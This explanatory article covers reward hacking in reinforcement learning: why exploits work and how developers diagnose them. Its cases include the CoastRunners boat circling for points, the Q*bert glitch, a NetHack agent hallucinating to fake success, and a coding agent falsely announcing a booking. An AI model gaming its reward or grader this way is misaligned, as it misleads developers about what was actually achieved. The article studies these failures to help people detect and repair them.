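# When developers cannot explain why an agent's exploit works

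## What an unexplained exploit is

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, something scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The method has produced programs that beat top professionals at Go and poker, and developers now use it to teach language models to write code. In a well-known failure called reward hacking, the score rewards something other than what the developers intended, and training steers the program toward that instead. The trick is often obvious once someone watches a recording. An exploit is unexplained when the developers can see the program do something odd, and can see the score jump when it does, but cannot say why the score jumps.

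The *agent* is the program that chooses the actions. The *environment* is everything the agent acts on during training, such as a game, a physics simulator or a sandbox full of code, together with the program that computes the score. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, and an *episode* is one run from start to reset. Training changes the *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what the agent observes into an action. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand stories about surprising AI behavior, gives the example of a household robot learning to put away a mug. The robot gets positive reward for bringing the mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Nobody tells it how to hold the mug, so its policy is whatever results from many attempts to increase the reward.

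The *grader* is whatever turns an episode into a score. In a video game, it may be just the points counter. For coding agents, it is usually a set of tests. In the setup that *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes, developers take a public software project, return it to a point before someone fixed a particular bug, give the agent the bug report, and run hidden tests on the code the agent leaves behind. People and other neural networks can also act as graders. The score depends on what the grader checks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, mentions an agent that ends its run by announcing that it has booked a flight. A grader that reads only the announcement will reward the agent even if the database holds no reservation.

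### The recorded score and the value the developers wanted

An exploit earns recorded score through some flaw, without delivering what the developers wanted. Describing one requires both the recorded score, which researchers call the proxy reward, and a measure of how much of what the developers wanted happened, which they call the true reward. Developers often cannot measure the true reward during training, and if they could do so easily, they would train on it.

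Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work this out for a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. If the robot cleans just the attic, it records 1 and delivers 1. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, it records 0 and delivers 2. Training that moves the robot from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic therefore improves the score and halves the value. In general, they call a proxy hackable if there is any pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

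$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect to earn. Leaving something out of the reward is not always fatal: if the robot's reward counts the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no such pair exists. The general result is bleaker. Once policies may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, the pair exists unless one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives every policy the same score and so teaches nothing. This is a theorem about which policies exist. It does not show that training will travel from the good one to the bad one, and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe their definition as conservative.

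A small experiment in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) shows how little the recorded score may reveal about true performance. The task is again cleaning, this time on a grid, and the experiment compares two hand-written policies. One always delivers dirt to the bin, and the other conceals whatever dirt it is standing on. Over 20 random layouts, the honest policy averaged a recorded score of 23.9 and a true score of 3.6. The concealing policy averaged a recorded score of 24.0 and a true score of 0.0, so anyone choosing by recorded score would have picked it.

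Nearly every policy is imperfect, so there has to be a cut-off below which a policy counts as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets it using a baseline policy. An agent that optimizes the proxy is hacking if it ends up with less true reward than the baseline earns. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy was average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. The average rose because traffic on the highway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps stopped completely, and the policy earned less true reward than typical human driving.

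The two numbers can also rise together at first and diverge later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a 2022 experiment in which researchers optimized against one learned grader and used a separate one to measure real quality. Real quality improved, peaked and then declined, while the optimized score kept rising. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between coding agents' success on the proxy task and on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. So an exploit may well appear in an agent that was making real progress earlier, and the score curve alone will not show when that changed.

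A behavior's strangeness is a poor guide to whether it is an exploit. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, many of the people watching in DeepMind's London office could not explain it, as one of them recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. But it was a very good move, which was what everybody wanted. A loophole can also help the user while lowering the agent's score. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the booking policy that left the customer better off than the expected answer would have.

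### CoastRunners

The best-known exploit in the field, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners, is also one of the best understood. Most players think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company used the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect finishing the race.

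The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than a boat can by completing the course normally.

The question "why does it work?" combines four questions, and all four have answers for CoastRunners.

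1. *What triggers the exploit?* Steering into the lagoon and circling at the right tempo.
2. *What mechanism in the environment pays for it?* Targets pay on every hit and they come back, so a closed loop past three of them keeps paying for as long as the episode lasts.
3. *How did the flaw get there?* The game's points suited players who would want to win the race anyway. OpenAI took those points over as the reward for an agent with no such wish.
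4. *Why did the policy come to use it?* Circling earned more than racing, and training favors whatever earns more. (OpenAI's post does not trace how the boat first wandered into the lagoon, but nobody needed that to see what was wrong.)

### When only some of the answers are known

Other fields divide "why" into separate questions in much the same way. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed studying machines with a scheme that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen devised for animals, which treats a behavior's mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history as separate questions. Fully understanding a bird's song, for example, requires knowing both what the bird learned and how its species evolved. For ordinary software bugs, the classification scheme in *Software Quality Engineering* (Tian, 2005) records a defect's type, its trigger, and where and when it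 entered the product as separate attributes.

With exploits, it is useful to separate what the agent did from why it worked, because developers may know only the first. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, could describe what their agent did to trigger a scoring bug in the arcade game Q\*bert, but could not explain why the game responded as it did.

Developers may also know what an agent did and why it was rewarded, but not how it was able to do it. PAIRED is a training method with three learners. Two of them, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt the same task, and the third, an adversary, sets the task's difficulty. The adversary's reward increases the further the antagonist outscores the protagonist, which is supposed to push it toward tasks that are difficult but possible. The method's inventors tried it on a robot-control problem, where the adversary could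 change the resistance of a joint during the episode. The adversary applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made things easier for the antagonist, which widened the score gap and so increased its reward. Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers never fully worked out how the adversary could tell the two agents apart. Perhaps the agents had come to visit different situations, and the adversary could identify each agent from its current situation. That is a guess, and without a better-supported explanation it is hard to know which piece of information to withhold from the adversary.

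In other cases, developers fully understand the flaw but are still unsure about the agent's intent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to deliberately add a logical bug to a clean environment so that researchers can check whether an agent uses it. Because they added the bug themselves, they know what triggers it and what it does. Yet they cannot always tell whether the agent used it intentionally, because a less capable model may trigger it by accident. In a single episode, a policy that occasionally stumbles into a bug can look the same as one that training has shaped around the bug.

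Sometimes the origin of an exploit is the easiest part to explain. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that careless preparation of the coding setup above can leave later project history in the copy the agent receives. That history can contain the real fix. A developer who knows about this mistake can look for it before any agent finds it.

### Flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment

Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the agent stays within the rules, but the scoring rewards the wrong thing. In the second, the scoring is reasonable, but the agent gets its points through a glitch or an unenforced constraint. They call the second kind a weakness of the environment, meaning the world the agent acts in, apart from the scoring rule. Repairing a flawed reward generally means changing what the agent earns points for, while repairing a flawed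 environment generally means fixing a bug or adding a constraint.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which teams of agents fight small battles inside the game StarCraft II, has produced both a reward flaw and an environment flaw. Its designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. One of the game's factions has shields that grow back, so the agents learned to delay killing its units, let the shields recover and shoot them down again. This was a flaw in the reward. In early experiments without the damage bonus, rewards also rose, but the researchers then found that the agents were running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Control then passed to StarCraft's built-in computer player, which fought fairly well. The designers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in player no longer took over, and Dharna and colleagues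 therefore classify the case as an environment flaw. They add that they would have classified it as a reward flaw if the designers had penalized the handover instead.

The label depends on which repair somebody chose, even though the agents' behavior would have been identical. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is "necessarily fuzzy". CoastRunners, which they put among the reward flaws, is also hard to classify. They think the boat would probably not have circled forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon, so the same scoring rule might have been harmless on another course.

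Skalse and colleagues encounter a related theoretical difficulty. Some researchers distinguish *tampering*, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that produces the reward, from *gaming*, in which it earns undeserved reward without interfering with that machinery. But a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if its inputs reflected the effects of tampering, so a case of tampering is arguably also a case of a badly written reward function.

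Other authors use different categories. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses four levels and gives the evaluator its own level, separate from the tools, logs and tests in the environment. This suits language models, whose grader is often another neural network that misjudges some outputs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates reward hacks from simulator bugs and gives a diagnostic question for each. For a suspected simulator bug, the question is whether a scripted policy can reproduce the behavior. This question is useful even when it is unclear which label applies. If a short list of fixed commands gets the same reward, the developers know what triggers the exploit and can study the flaw without the neural network that found it.

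### The developers' problem

The team has an agent with a high recorded score and behavior that nobody wanted. They can replay the episodes and watch the exploit work, and they may have a fair idea of what triggers it. But they do not know the mechanism, so they cannot tell whether the flaw is one bad line of code or a sign of a larger problem, or whether slightly different behavior would score just as well. They also have other things to fix. Over the single training run that *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes, developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, even though they had audited the environments before the run began.

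Developers can respond in three ways. They can investigate the cause by starting from a trigger they can reproduce, working back to the mechanism, and then finding the flaw's origin, since whoever made the mistake may have made it elsewhere. They can patch the environment so that the exploit no longer earns reward. Repairing the flaw itself requires knowing the mechanism, but blocking access to it may require knowing only the trigger. Or they can penalize the behavior by subtracting reward or discarding the episode whenever a detector flags the exploit, which requires a reliable sign that the exploit is happening but not an explanation of why it earns reward. Developers can do any of these without first knowing why the policy came to use the flaw, but they face that question when they have to decide what to do with the agent they have already trained.

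## How training finds exploits nobody understands

People who exploit a bug in a game usually have some idea of what they are doing, but training can find an exploit without any such understanding. It makes high-scoring behavior more likely whatever the reason for the score, so a point earned through a programmer's mistake counts as much as one earned by skill.

The method that found the Q\*bert bug shows this clearly because it is so simple. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy, a form of trial-and-error search that dates from the 1970s. They wanted to know whether such a basic method could match a more specialized evolution strategy that OpenAI had recently used to train agents on Atari games, and they were not looking for bugs. The basic method roughly matched OpenAI's across eight games, doing significantly better in 9 of 24 comparisons and worse in 7.

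### One round of an evolution strategy

The policy in these experiments was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, called parameters. It took in four recent screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 gray pixels, and output a joystick action. Training started from random parameters, then repeated the following round up to thousands of times.

1. Make 798 copies of the network and add a small random amount to every parameter of every copy.
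2. Let each copy play one episode and record its game score.
3. Sort the copies by score and discard all but the best 50.
4. Take a weighted average of the random changes in those 50 copies, giving the best copies the most weight, and add it to the original network. The result is the starting network for the next round.

(The odd number 798 comes from the hardware. The researchers had 400 processors, kept one of them busy testing the current network, and gave each of the others two copies.)

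In symbols, let $\theta_t$ be the network's parameters in round $t$. Copy $i$ plays with parameters $\theta_t + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of random numbers and $\sigma$ sets how large the changes are. If we number the copies from best to worst, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma\sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50}(\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}.$$

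The best copy gets 8.2 percent of the weight, the fiftieth gets about 0.02 percent, and the top ten together get just over half.

The formula uses only one thing from the game, the order of the copies by score. It has no term for the game's rules, its code, or anything a copy did while playing. The size of the score doesn't matter either, so a copy that wins its round by a million points gets the same 8.2 percent as a copy that wins by ten.

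Most reinforcement learning puts the randomness in the actions instead of the parameters. The network gives each possible action a probability, and the agent draws its actions at random using those probabilities. Training then adjusts the parameters along a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change raises the expected reward fastest. For REINFORCE, a classic algorithm of this type, the gradient is

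$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $R$ is the total reward for the episode and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. In words: make the actions from each episode more likely, in proportion to the reward that the episode earned.

Computing this requires derivatives of the network but not of the game. $R$ enters the formula only as a number, so the formula is the same even if a bug produced that number. Chrabaszcz and colleagues show that OpenAI's evolution strategy is based on the same identity, with random parameters in place of random actions. One practical difference is that the size of the reward matters in the REINFORCE formula, so an extremely high score can cause an extremely large step. Some developers clip rewards to prevent this.

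### Rare accidents in many episodes

Suppose that some odd sequence of moves sets off a bug, and that a copy stumbles into it in 1 of every 10,000 episodes. A person who plays twenty games a day would need about 500 days to play that many. In a single round of 798 episodes, the chance that at least one copy hits the bug is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{798} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 8 percent. The chance grows quickly with the number of rounds:

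| Rounds | Trigger hit in 1 of 10,000 episodes | Trigger hit in 1 of 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 55% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 55% |

A one-in-10,000 accident is almost certain to happen within the first few hundred rounds, and even a one-in-a-million accident is more likely than not to happen by the thousandth round.

These figures hold only if the episodes are independent and the chance stays constant. In real training, the chance changes as the policy changes. For example, a policy that dies at the start of a level cannot reach a bug at the end of it, but ordinary progress can bring that bug within reach.

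A single hit has little effect. The copy that hit the bug ranks first in its round, but its random changes still get only 8.2 percent of the weight. The hit may also have resulted from how the episode happened to begin rather than from the copy's parameters. But if the parameters did help, the next round's copies are slightly more likely to hit the bug. Once 1 copy in 798 hits it, a round contains one hit on average. Once about 1 in 16 does, and assuming that a hit outscores everything else, hits can fill all 50 places, and ordinary good play then has no influence on the update.

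The search is not clever, and it misses a lot. The same procedure that found an obscure bug in one game mostly failed to learn to come up for air in the submarine game Seaquest. Most of the evolution-strategy runs ended with an agent that dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right until its oxygen ran out. That easy strategy scored far better than random play, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think their method had trouble escaping from it.

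### The Q\*bert bug

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Landing on a cube changes its color, and the player completes the level by changing every cube while avoiding enemies, mainly a spring-shaped one called Coily that chases the player. The agents played the version for the Atari 2600, a home console.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe two strange strategies that their method found in this game. In one, instead of completing the level, the agent waited until an enemy was right next to it and then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy jumped after it. The agent lost a life, but according to the researchers the kill earned enough points to gain an extra life, so the agent could repeat this over and over. As with the CoastRunners exploit, a viewer can see what the agent does and plausibly explain why it earns points.

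In the other strategy, the agent completed the first level and then kept jumping from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level as it should have. Instead, the platforms began to blink and the score rose rapidly, reaching close to a million points by the time the episode hit its length limit. The researchers write that this happened "for a reason unknown to us".

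The bug did not appear every time. When the researchers tested the final network in 30 episodes, 22 ended with a low score. The network had the same parameters in all 30 and always chose its top-rated action. The episodes differed at the start, where the researchers had the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. That small shift in timing was apparently enough to determine whether the bug appeared some minutes later.

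The paper's table of results shows the same pattern to anyone who does a little arithmetic. It gives this network an average score of 263,242 with a spread (standard deviation) of 433,050, which looks bizarre until one splits the episodes into two groups. If $k$ of the 30 episodes scored $H$ and the others scored $L$, then

$$\text{mean} = L + \frac{k}{30}(H-L), \qquad \text{spread} = \frac{\sqrt{k(30-k)}}{30}\,(H-L).$$

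With $k = 8$, the reported figures require $H$ to be about 981,000 and $L$ to be about 2,100. (The other common definition of the spread, which divides by 29, gives about 969,000 and 6,500.) These values match "close to 1 million" and "a low score" very well. With nine successes, the failures would have to average less than zero, and with seven, the successes would have to average more than a million. The average of 263,242 therefore combines eight very high scores with 22 low ones, and none of the 30 episodes scored close to it.

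The failures really were poor. The researchers trained three networks on Q\*bert with this method, and one of the two that missed the bug averaged 16,673 points with a spread of only 6. The other averaged 5,137. The network that found the bug was therefore probably a worse Q\*bert player than the better of its siblings whenever the bug failed to appear. (Each copy played only one episode per round, so a network could win rounds without being reliable.)

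Luck also played a large part in whether training found the bug. When the researchers saved the three networks partway through training, at a point they label "1 hour", none averaged more than 8,000. By the end, at "5 hours", one had found the bug. The researchers also trained three networks for the same length of time with their reimplementation of OpenAI's strategy. All three missed the bug, and the best averaged 12,775. A team that had trained only one network might well have concluded that the game had no bug.

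Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert* reprints the researchers' guess, given to the technology news site The Register, about how the policy came to use the bug. The agent first had to learn to almost complete the first level, through many small improvements. Then, they suspect, one copy ran into the bug and got the highest weight in its round, which slowly pulled later copies toward the same place. This is the process described above, and it is very plausible, but the researchers did not report tracing it through the saved rounds.

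They also thought that standard reinforcement learning might have struggled to find this bug. They did not know exactly what triggered it, but perhaps the agent had to waste time or even lose a life. Algorithms that learn from each small reward tend to favor quick gains and would move away from such behavior. An evolution strategy uses only the final score, so a setback during the game does no harm if that score is high enough.

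### What players found out later

In 2018, the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human player was believed to have found the tricks before. Warren Davis, who had worked on the original arcade game, told the BBC that the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same, though he did not know the home version's code.

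The agent had played on an emulator, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer, and hobbyists wondered whether the fault was there rather than in the game. One player raised this possibility in a thread that LS650 (2018) started on AtariAge, a forum for Atari enthusiasts. In a thread started by mckafka99 (2018), another player tried to move after completing the level, could not, and also suspected the emulator. The difference would matter to a developer because a bug in the emulator could affect every game in the benchmark, while a bug in the cartridge affects only Q\*bert.

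About a month after the news broke, a player called gsampson35 settled the matter by producing the glitch on an actual console. The trick, as gsampson35 explained in mckafka99's thread, was to follow the agent's pattern, pause for a split second when the level ended, and only then move. Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a page that collects the game's bugs and secrets, explains why simple imitation had failed. Anyone who repeats the agent's exact moves, on a real console or on the emulator Stella, sees a red Coily appear, after which the next round begins as normal. A slight pause before the first jump after the level ends makes the glitch work. (Kotaku Australia adds that players have reproduced it in tool-assisted speedruns, where they prepare the inputs in advance with software, but it does not point to a particular run.)

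The trigger depended on timing as well as moves, so a developer who wrote down only the moves could not have reproduced the exploit. Players later learned a fair amount about how the glitch behaves. At first Q\*bert can move only on the bottom two rows, and to climb higher, the player has to jump while the current square is blue. Jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left, one of the floating platforms beside the pyramid, returns the game to normal after a moment of garbled graphics and a black Coily at the top. Working out which conditions are necessary to trigger the glitch is a separate, laborious job.

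People had probably seen the bug before. In mckafka99's thread, a player called FujiSkunk recalled that it used to happen fairly often when they tugged at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, hoping for a fast start to the next level. They could never trigger it consistently and usually died before they could benefit from it. They were also fairly sure that Coily had to be on the board when the level ended. Another player, in LS650's thread, remembered seeing it once on real hardware without knowing what had triggered it. These are memories from years earlier, so they prove little, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. People do stumble into rare bugs, but they have no procedure that plays hundreds of games at once and builds on every lucky accident.

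The players' notes also cast some doubt on the explanation of the exploit that seemed easy to understand. The Compendium credits the Freiburg researchers with a second glitch, in which Q\*bert jumps off the left side near the top of the pyramid with Coily close behind and *does not lose a life*. This looks very much like the baiting strategy, which the researchers had described as losing a life and earning it back with points. If it is the same trick, the researchers correctly identified what triggers it but misunderstood how it works.

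### Looking for the fault in the code

The closest thing to an explanation of the blinking platforms came in July 2020, when a user called ChildOfCv revived LS650's thread with a theory based on how the game uses the console's memory. The game has a timer that counts down the end-of-level bonus, and the level ends when this timer reaches zero. In memory, the timer comes directly after a list of horizontal positions that the game uses to draw the objects bouncing down the pyramid. According to the theory, the bug then works like this:

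1. Coily's movement runs on a countdown. At 7 he picks his next square, and at 0 he moves there. When a level ends, the game freezes him by setting the countdown to 32. If he had already picked a square but had not yet moved, he later passes 7 again, picks again, and moves two squares instead of one.
2. In the agent's pattern, the level ended with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above. A double move would put Coily in row 7, below the bottom of the pyramid.
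3. The game goes on recording Coily's horizontal position. The place in memory where it writes the position for row 7 is the bonus timer.
4. The game keeps overwriting the timer, so the timer never reaches zero and the level never ends.

This theory is attractive because writing past the end of a list is one of the most common programming mistakes. It would explain why Coily disappears from the screen, and it fits FujiSkunk's recollection, posted two years earlier, that Coily had to be on the board. It does not obviously explain why the pause or the color of the square matters.

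ChildOfCv called it "just a theory" and had not yet reproduced the glitch on a system that shows the contents of memory. A simple test would be to trigger the glitch and watch the memory location that holds the timer, but nobody seems to have published the result. Players know how to trigger the Q\*bert bug, but its cause remains undocumented.

### The yellow mold

An evolution strategy has to find an exploit by chance before it can build on it. Some exploits require such a long chain of unlikely steps that a weak search will almost never find them, so they remain undiscovered until someone uses a stronger search.

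In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) encountered this with NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and a new random layout in every game. One standard task for agents is to find a character called the Oracle. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which defines the task, the Oracle is between levels five and nine of the dungeon, and the agent gets a reward only for reaching it. An agent that plays well but dies on level four gets nothing. Before Motif, no method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

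Motif adds a reward for appearing to play well. NetHack describes events in short messages, such as "The door opens." The researchers had a language model, Llama 2, compare 500,000 pairs of game observations and judge from the messages which one in each pair was the better sign of good play. They trained a small network to turn these judgments into a numerical reward, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent on that reward plus the one for reaching the Oracle. The reward for a message shrank each time it recurred within an episode, which discouraged the agent from repeating one rewarded event indefinitely.

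The researchers recorded the agent reaching the Oracle in about 30 percent of episodes, though Dharna and colleagues give 40 percent when retelling the case. But when the researchers examined the agent's behavior, they found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters from elsewhere in the game. The agent then found another monster and stayed next to it without attacking, even if the monster attacked first. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The success check is based on what the neighboring character appears to be, so the task was marked complete.

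Unlike the Q\*bert bug, this one has a known mechanism, and the researchers could write a version of the task without it. In that version, success counts only if the agent is not hallucinating. Motif agents still found the real Oracle, though less often.

The flaw had been there for earlier agents too, but they had no realistic way of reaching it. An agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the Oracle reward alone did not discover the trick, and none of the other exploration methods they tried made meaningful progress on the task. The trick takes a long chain of steps, and the Oracle reward gives nothing for completing half of it. The reward from Llama 2 does reinforce some of the steps. Agents trained on it alone lived longer and killed more monsters, and two of the messages it rewarded most were offers to eat a corpse, though the researchers do not say whether this helped the agent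 find the exploit. The agent needed both rewards, because it used skills learned from the language model's reward to exploit the Oracle reward.

The strength of the language model also seems to have mattered. Agents completed the Oracle task much more consistently with judgments from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than with judgments from the 13-billion or 7-billion versions. Since agents in the main experiment completed the task by hallucinating, the larger model's judgments probably made the exploit easier to find. Dharna and colleagues conclude that developers should never assume an environment is free of reward hacks, because a more capable search may uncover one that earlier methods missed.

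That seems right, though capability is not the only factor. The more basic of two evolution strategies found the Q\*bert bug, in one run out of three. In NetHack, the exploit went away when Klissarov and colleagues reworded their instructions to Llama 2, keeping the meaning nearly the same. For example, the new wording asked for comments on uncertainty and said "messages" instead of "descriptions". With that wording, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the Oracle as intended. A team that had happened to start with the reworded version would have seen the agent do exactly what they wanted, even though the environment's success check was still broken.

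## Cases in simulators and physical hardware

Klissarov and colleagues could explain the yellow mold trick after looking closely at their agent's behavior, but the Q\*bert bug still has no confirmed cause. Exploits in robot simulators and physical circuits also vary widely in how easily they can be explained, and for some, watching a recording is enough. Dharna and colleagues describe one such case from 2024, in which Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot with a method that searches for as many different gaits as possible. The method sorted gaits by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and the researchers assumed that a share of zero was impossible. Simulators for this task usually end the episode when the robot's torso drops too low. When the researchers removed that rule to see what would happen, the robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, with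 its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground.

Other cases required measurements, and in several of them the measurements answered only some of the questions.

### The evolved radio

An oscillator turns a steady power supply into a signal that repeats at a fixed rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains. Large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip, so Paul Layzell, then a researcher at the University of Sussex, tried to evolve an oscillator without capacitors. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment.

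The equipment was a board with ten transistors, which can amplify signals, and a grid of electronic switches that a computer could set. The target output frequency was 25,000 cycles per second (25 kHz). A genetic algorithm, a relative of the evolution strategy that found the Q\*bert bug, tried a population of switch settings on the real board, measured the output of each, and bred new settings from those that scored best.

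In preliminary runs, Layzell had rewarded only oscillation. Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. He therefore added a reward for any output at all, even noise. For a signal above 60 Hz, the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr),$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, $k$ is a constant, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies measured. A signal at 60 Hz or below earned only $a$. That rule prevented the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply from counting as oscillation, so the researchers had thought about interference. They had apparently not thought about radio.

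Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators with frequencies within 1 percent of the target. But some circuits that scored well were amplifying radio signals already in the room. An oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed that their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

Such a signal could pass for an oscillator because the computer observed each circuit so briefly. It took 20 readings, 100 microseconds apart, for a total of only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz. The signal's behavior after that did not affect the score. If a signal wandered between 24 and 26 kHz during the window and averaged 25 kHz, $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ would be 0.92, and the circuit would get 92 percent of the largest possible frequency bonus.

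Bird and Layzell emphasize that the score rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise. That probably explains why the search began to favor these circuits, but most of the points must have come from the frequency bonus. If both terms are in volts, as the description of the instruments suggests, a perfect signal earned a bonus of 3, while a 50-millivolt output added only 0.05 through $a$. The frequency meter responded to anything above 10 millivolts, so a faint signal could still earn the bonus.

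A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current from it. The copper tracks printed on the board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with an impedance (opposition to current) of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed the high impedance by having someone put a hand near one of these circuits. The output voltage rose and stayed high, but it fell if the person was electrically grounded.

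Bird and Layzell attribute the signals to nearby PCs. They do not report switching the PCs off or identifying which part of them was transmitting, so this attribution is an inference. The rest of the mechanism is very clear.

The circuits that worked as intended were harder to explain. Oscilloscope measurements ruled out one possible explanation, that a typical circuit produced its frequency by combining two others. When the researchers replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. The simulated circuits did not oscillate, even though the simulations included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected the hardware to have. The switches almost certainly played an important part, but the researchers could not probe the circuitry inside them.

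Engineers disagree about how much it matters that they can't explain why a design works. In Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), Jason Lohn, who led NASA's research on evolved hardware, said that some want to know what is inside the black box, and that these are "the people we can't really help," while others are happy if it does what it should.

### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson, another Sussex researcher, evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The circuit did what he wanted, so it was not an exploit. But like a developer with an unexplained exploit, he had a high-scoring result that visibly worked for unknown reasons.

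The circuit occupied 100 cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. The circuit had no clock or other timing component. A genetic algorithm tested 50 circuits per generation on the actual chip. It played each circuit ten half-second bursts of sound and compared the average output voltage for the two tones. The experiment ran for two to three weeks.

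The search found a real exploit early on, and Thompson understood it. A circuit that copies its input to its output is useless and should have scored zero. But the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the 1 kHz and 10 kHz inputs, so copying earned a little reward, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Thompson removed the reward by weighting the 10 kHz readings about 0.7 percent more heavily than the 1 kHz readings.

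By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors. To find out which cells it used, Thompson first traced every connection that could lead to the output, which eliminated about half of the wires and cells. A program then repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant value, and tested the circuit again. It restored the cell if performance fell and otherwise left it fixed.

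Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet holding one such cell constant severely degraded the circuit. Others, in the top left corner, had effects so small that the automatic test missed them when it checked the cells individually, and Thompson noticed only after the program had held all of them constant. To check those cells, Thompson watched an oscilloscope for several minutes after each change. The paper suggests that the unconnected cells influenced their neighbors through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but it does not test either idea.

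Thompson and Layzell later found that the circuit behaved in a way its logic diagram didn't explain. Each tone is a square wave, alternating between high and low voltage. The high part lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 at 10 kHz. The circuit changed its output only after the high part ended, and reached the right answer within 200 nanoseconds. Something in the chip must have kept a record of how long the voltage had been high. But according to the logic diagram, all the circuit's feedback loops settle into a fixed state almost as soon as the voltage goes high, so nothing that could measure time should still have been running.

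The researchers looked for hidden activity in the circuit. They measured the chip's power consumption, which dropped to its idle level while the input was high. They routed internal signals to the chip's outer pins, one at a time, and saw no activity in any of the loops, although the extra wiring sometimes altered the circuit's behavior or stopped it from working. They also built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to see from outside, and it detected none. Neither a software simulation nor a copy of the circuit made from separate chips reproduced the behavior.

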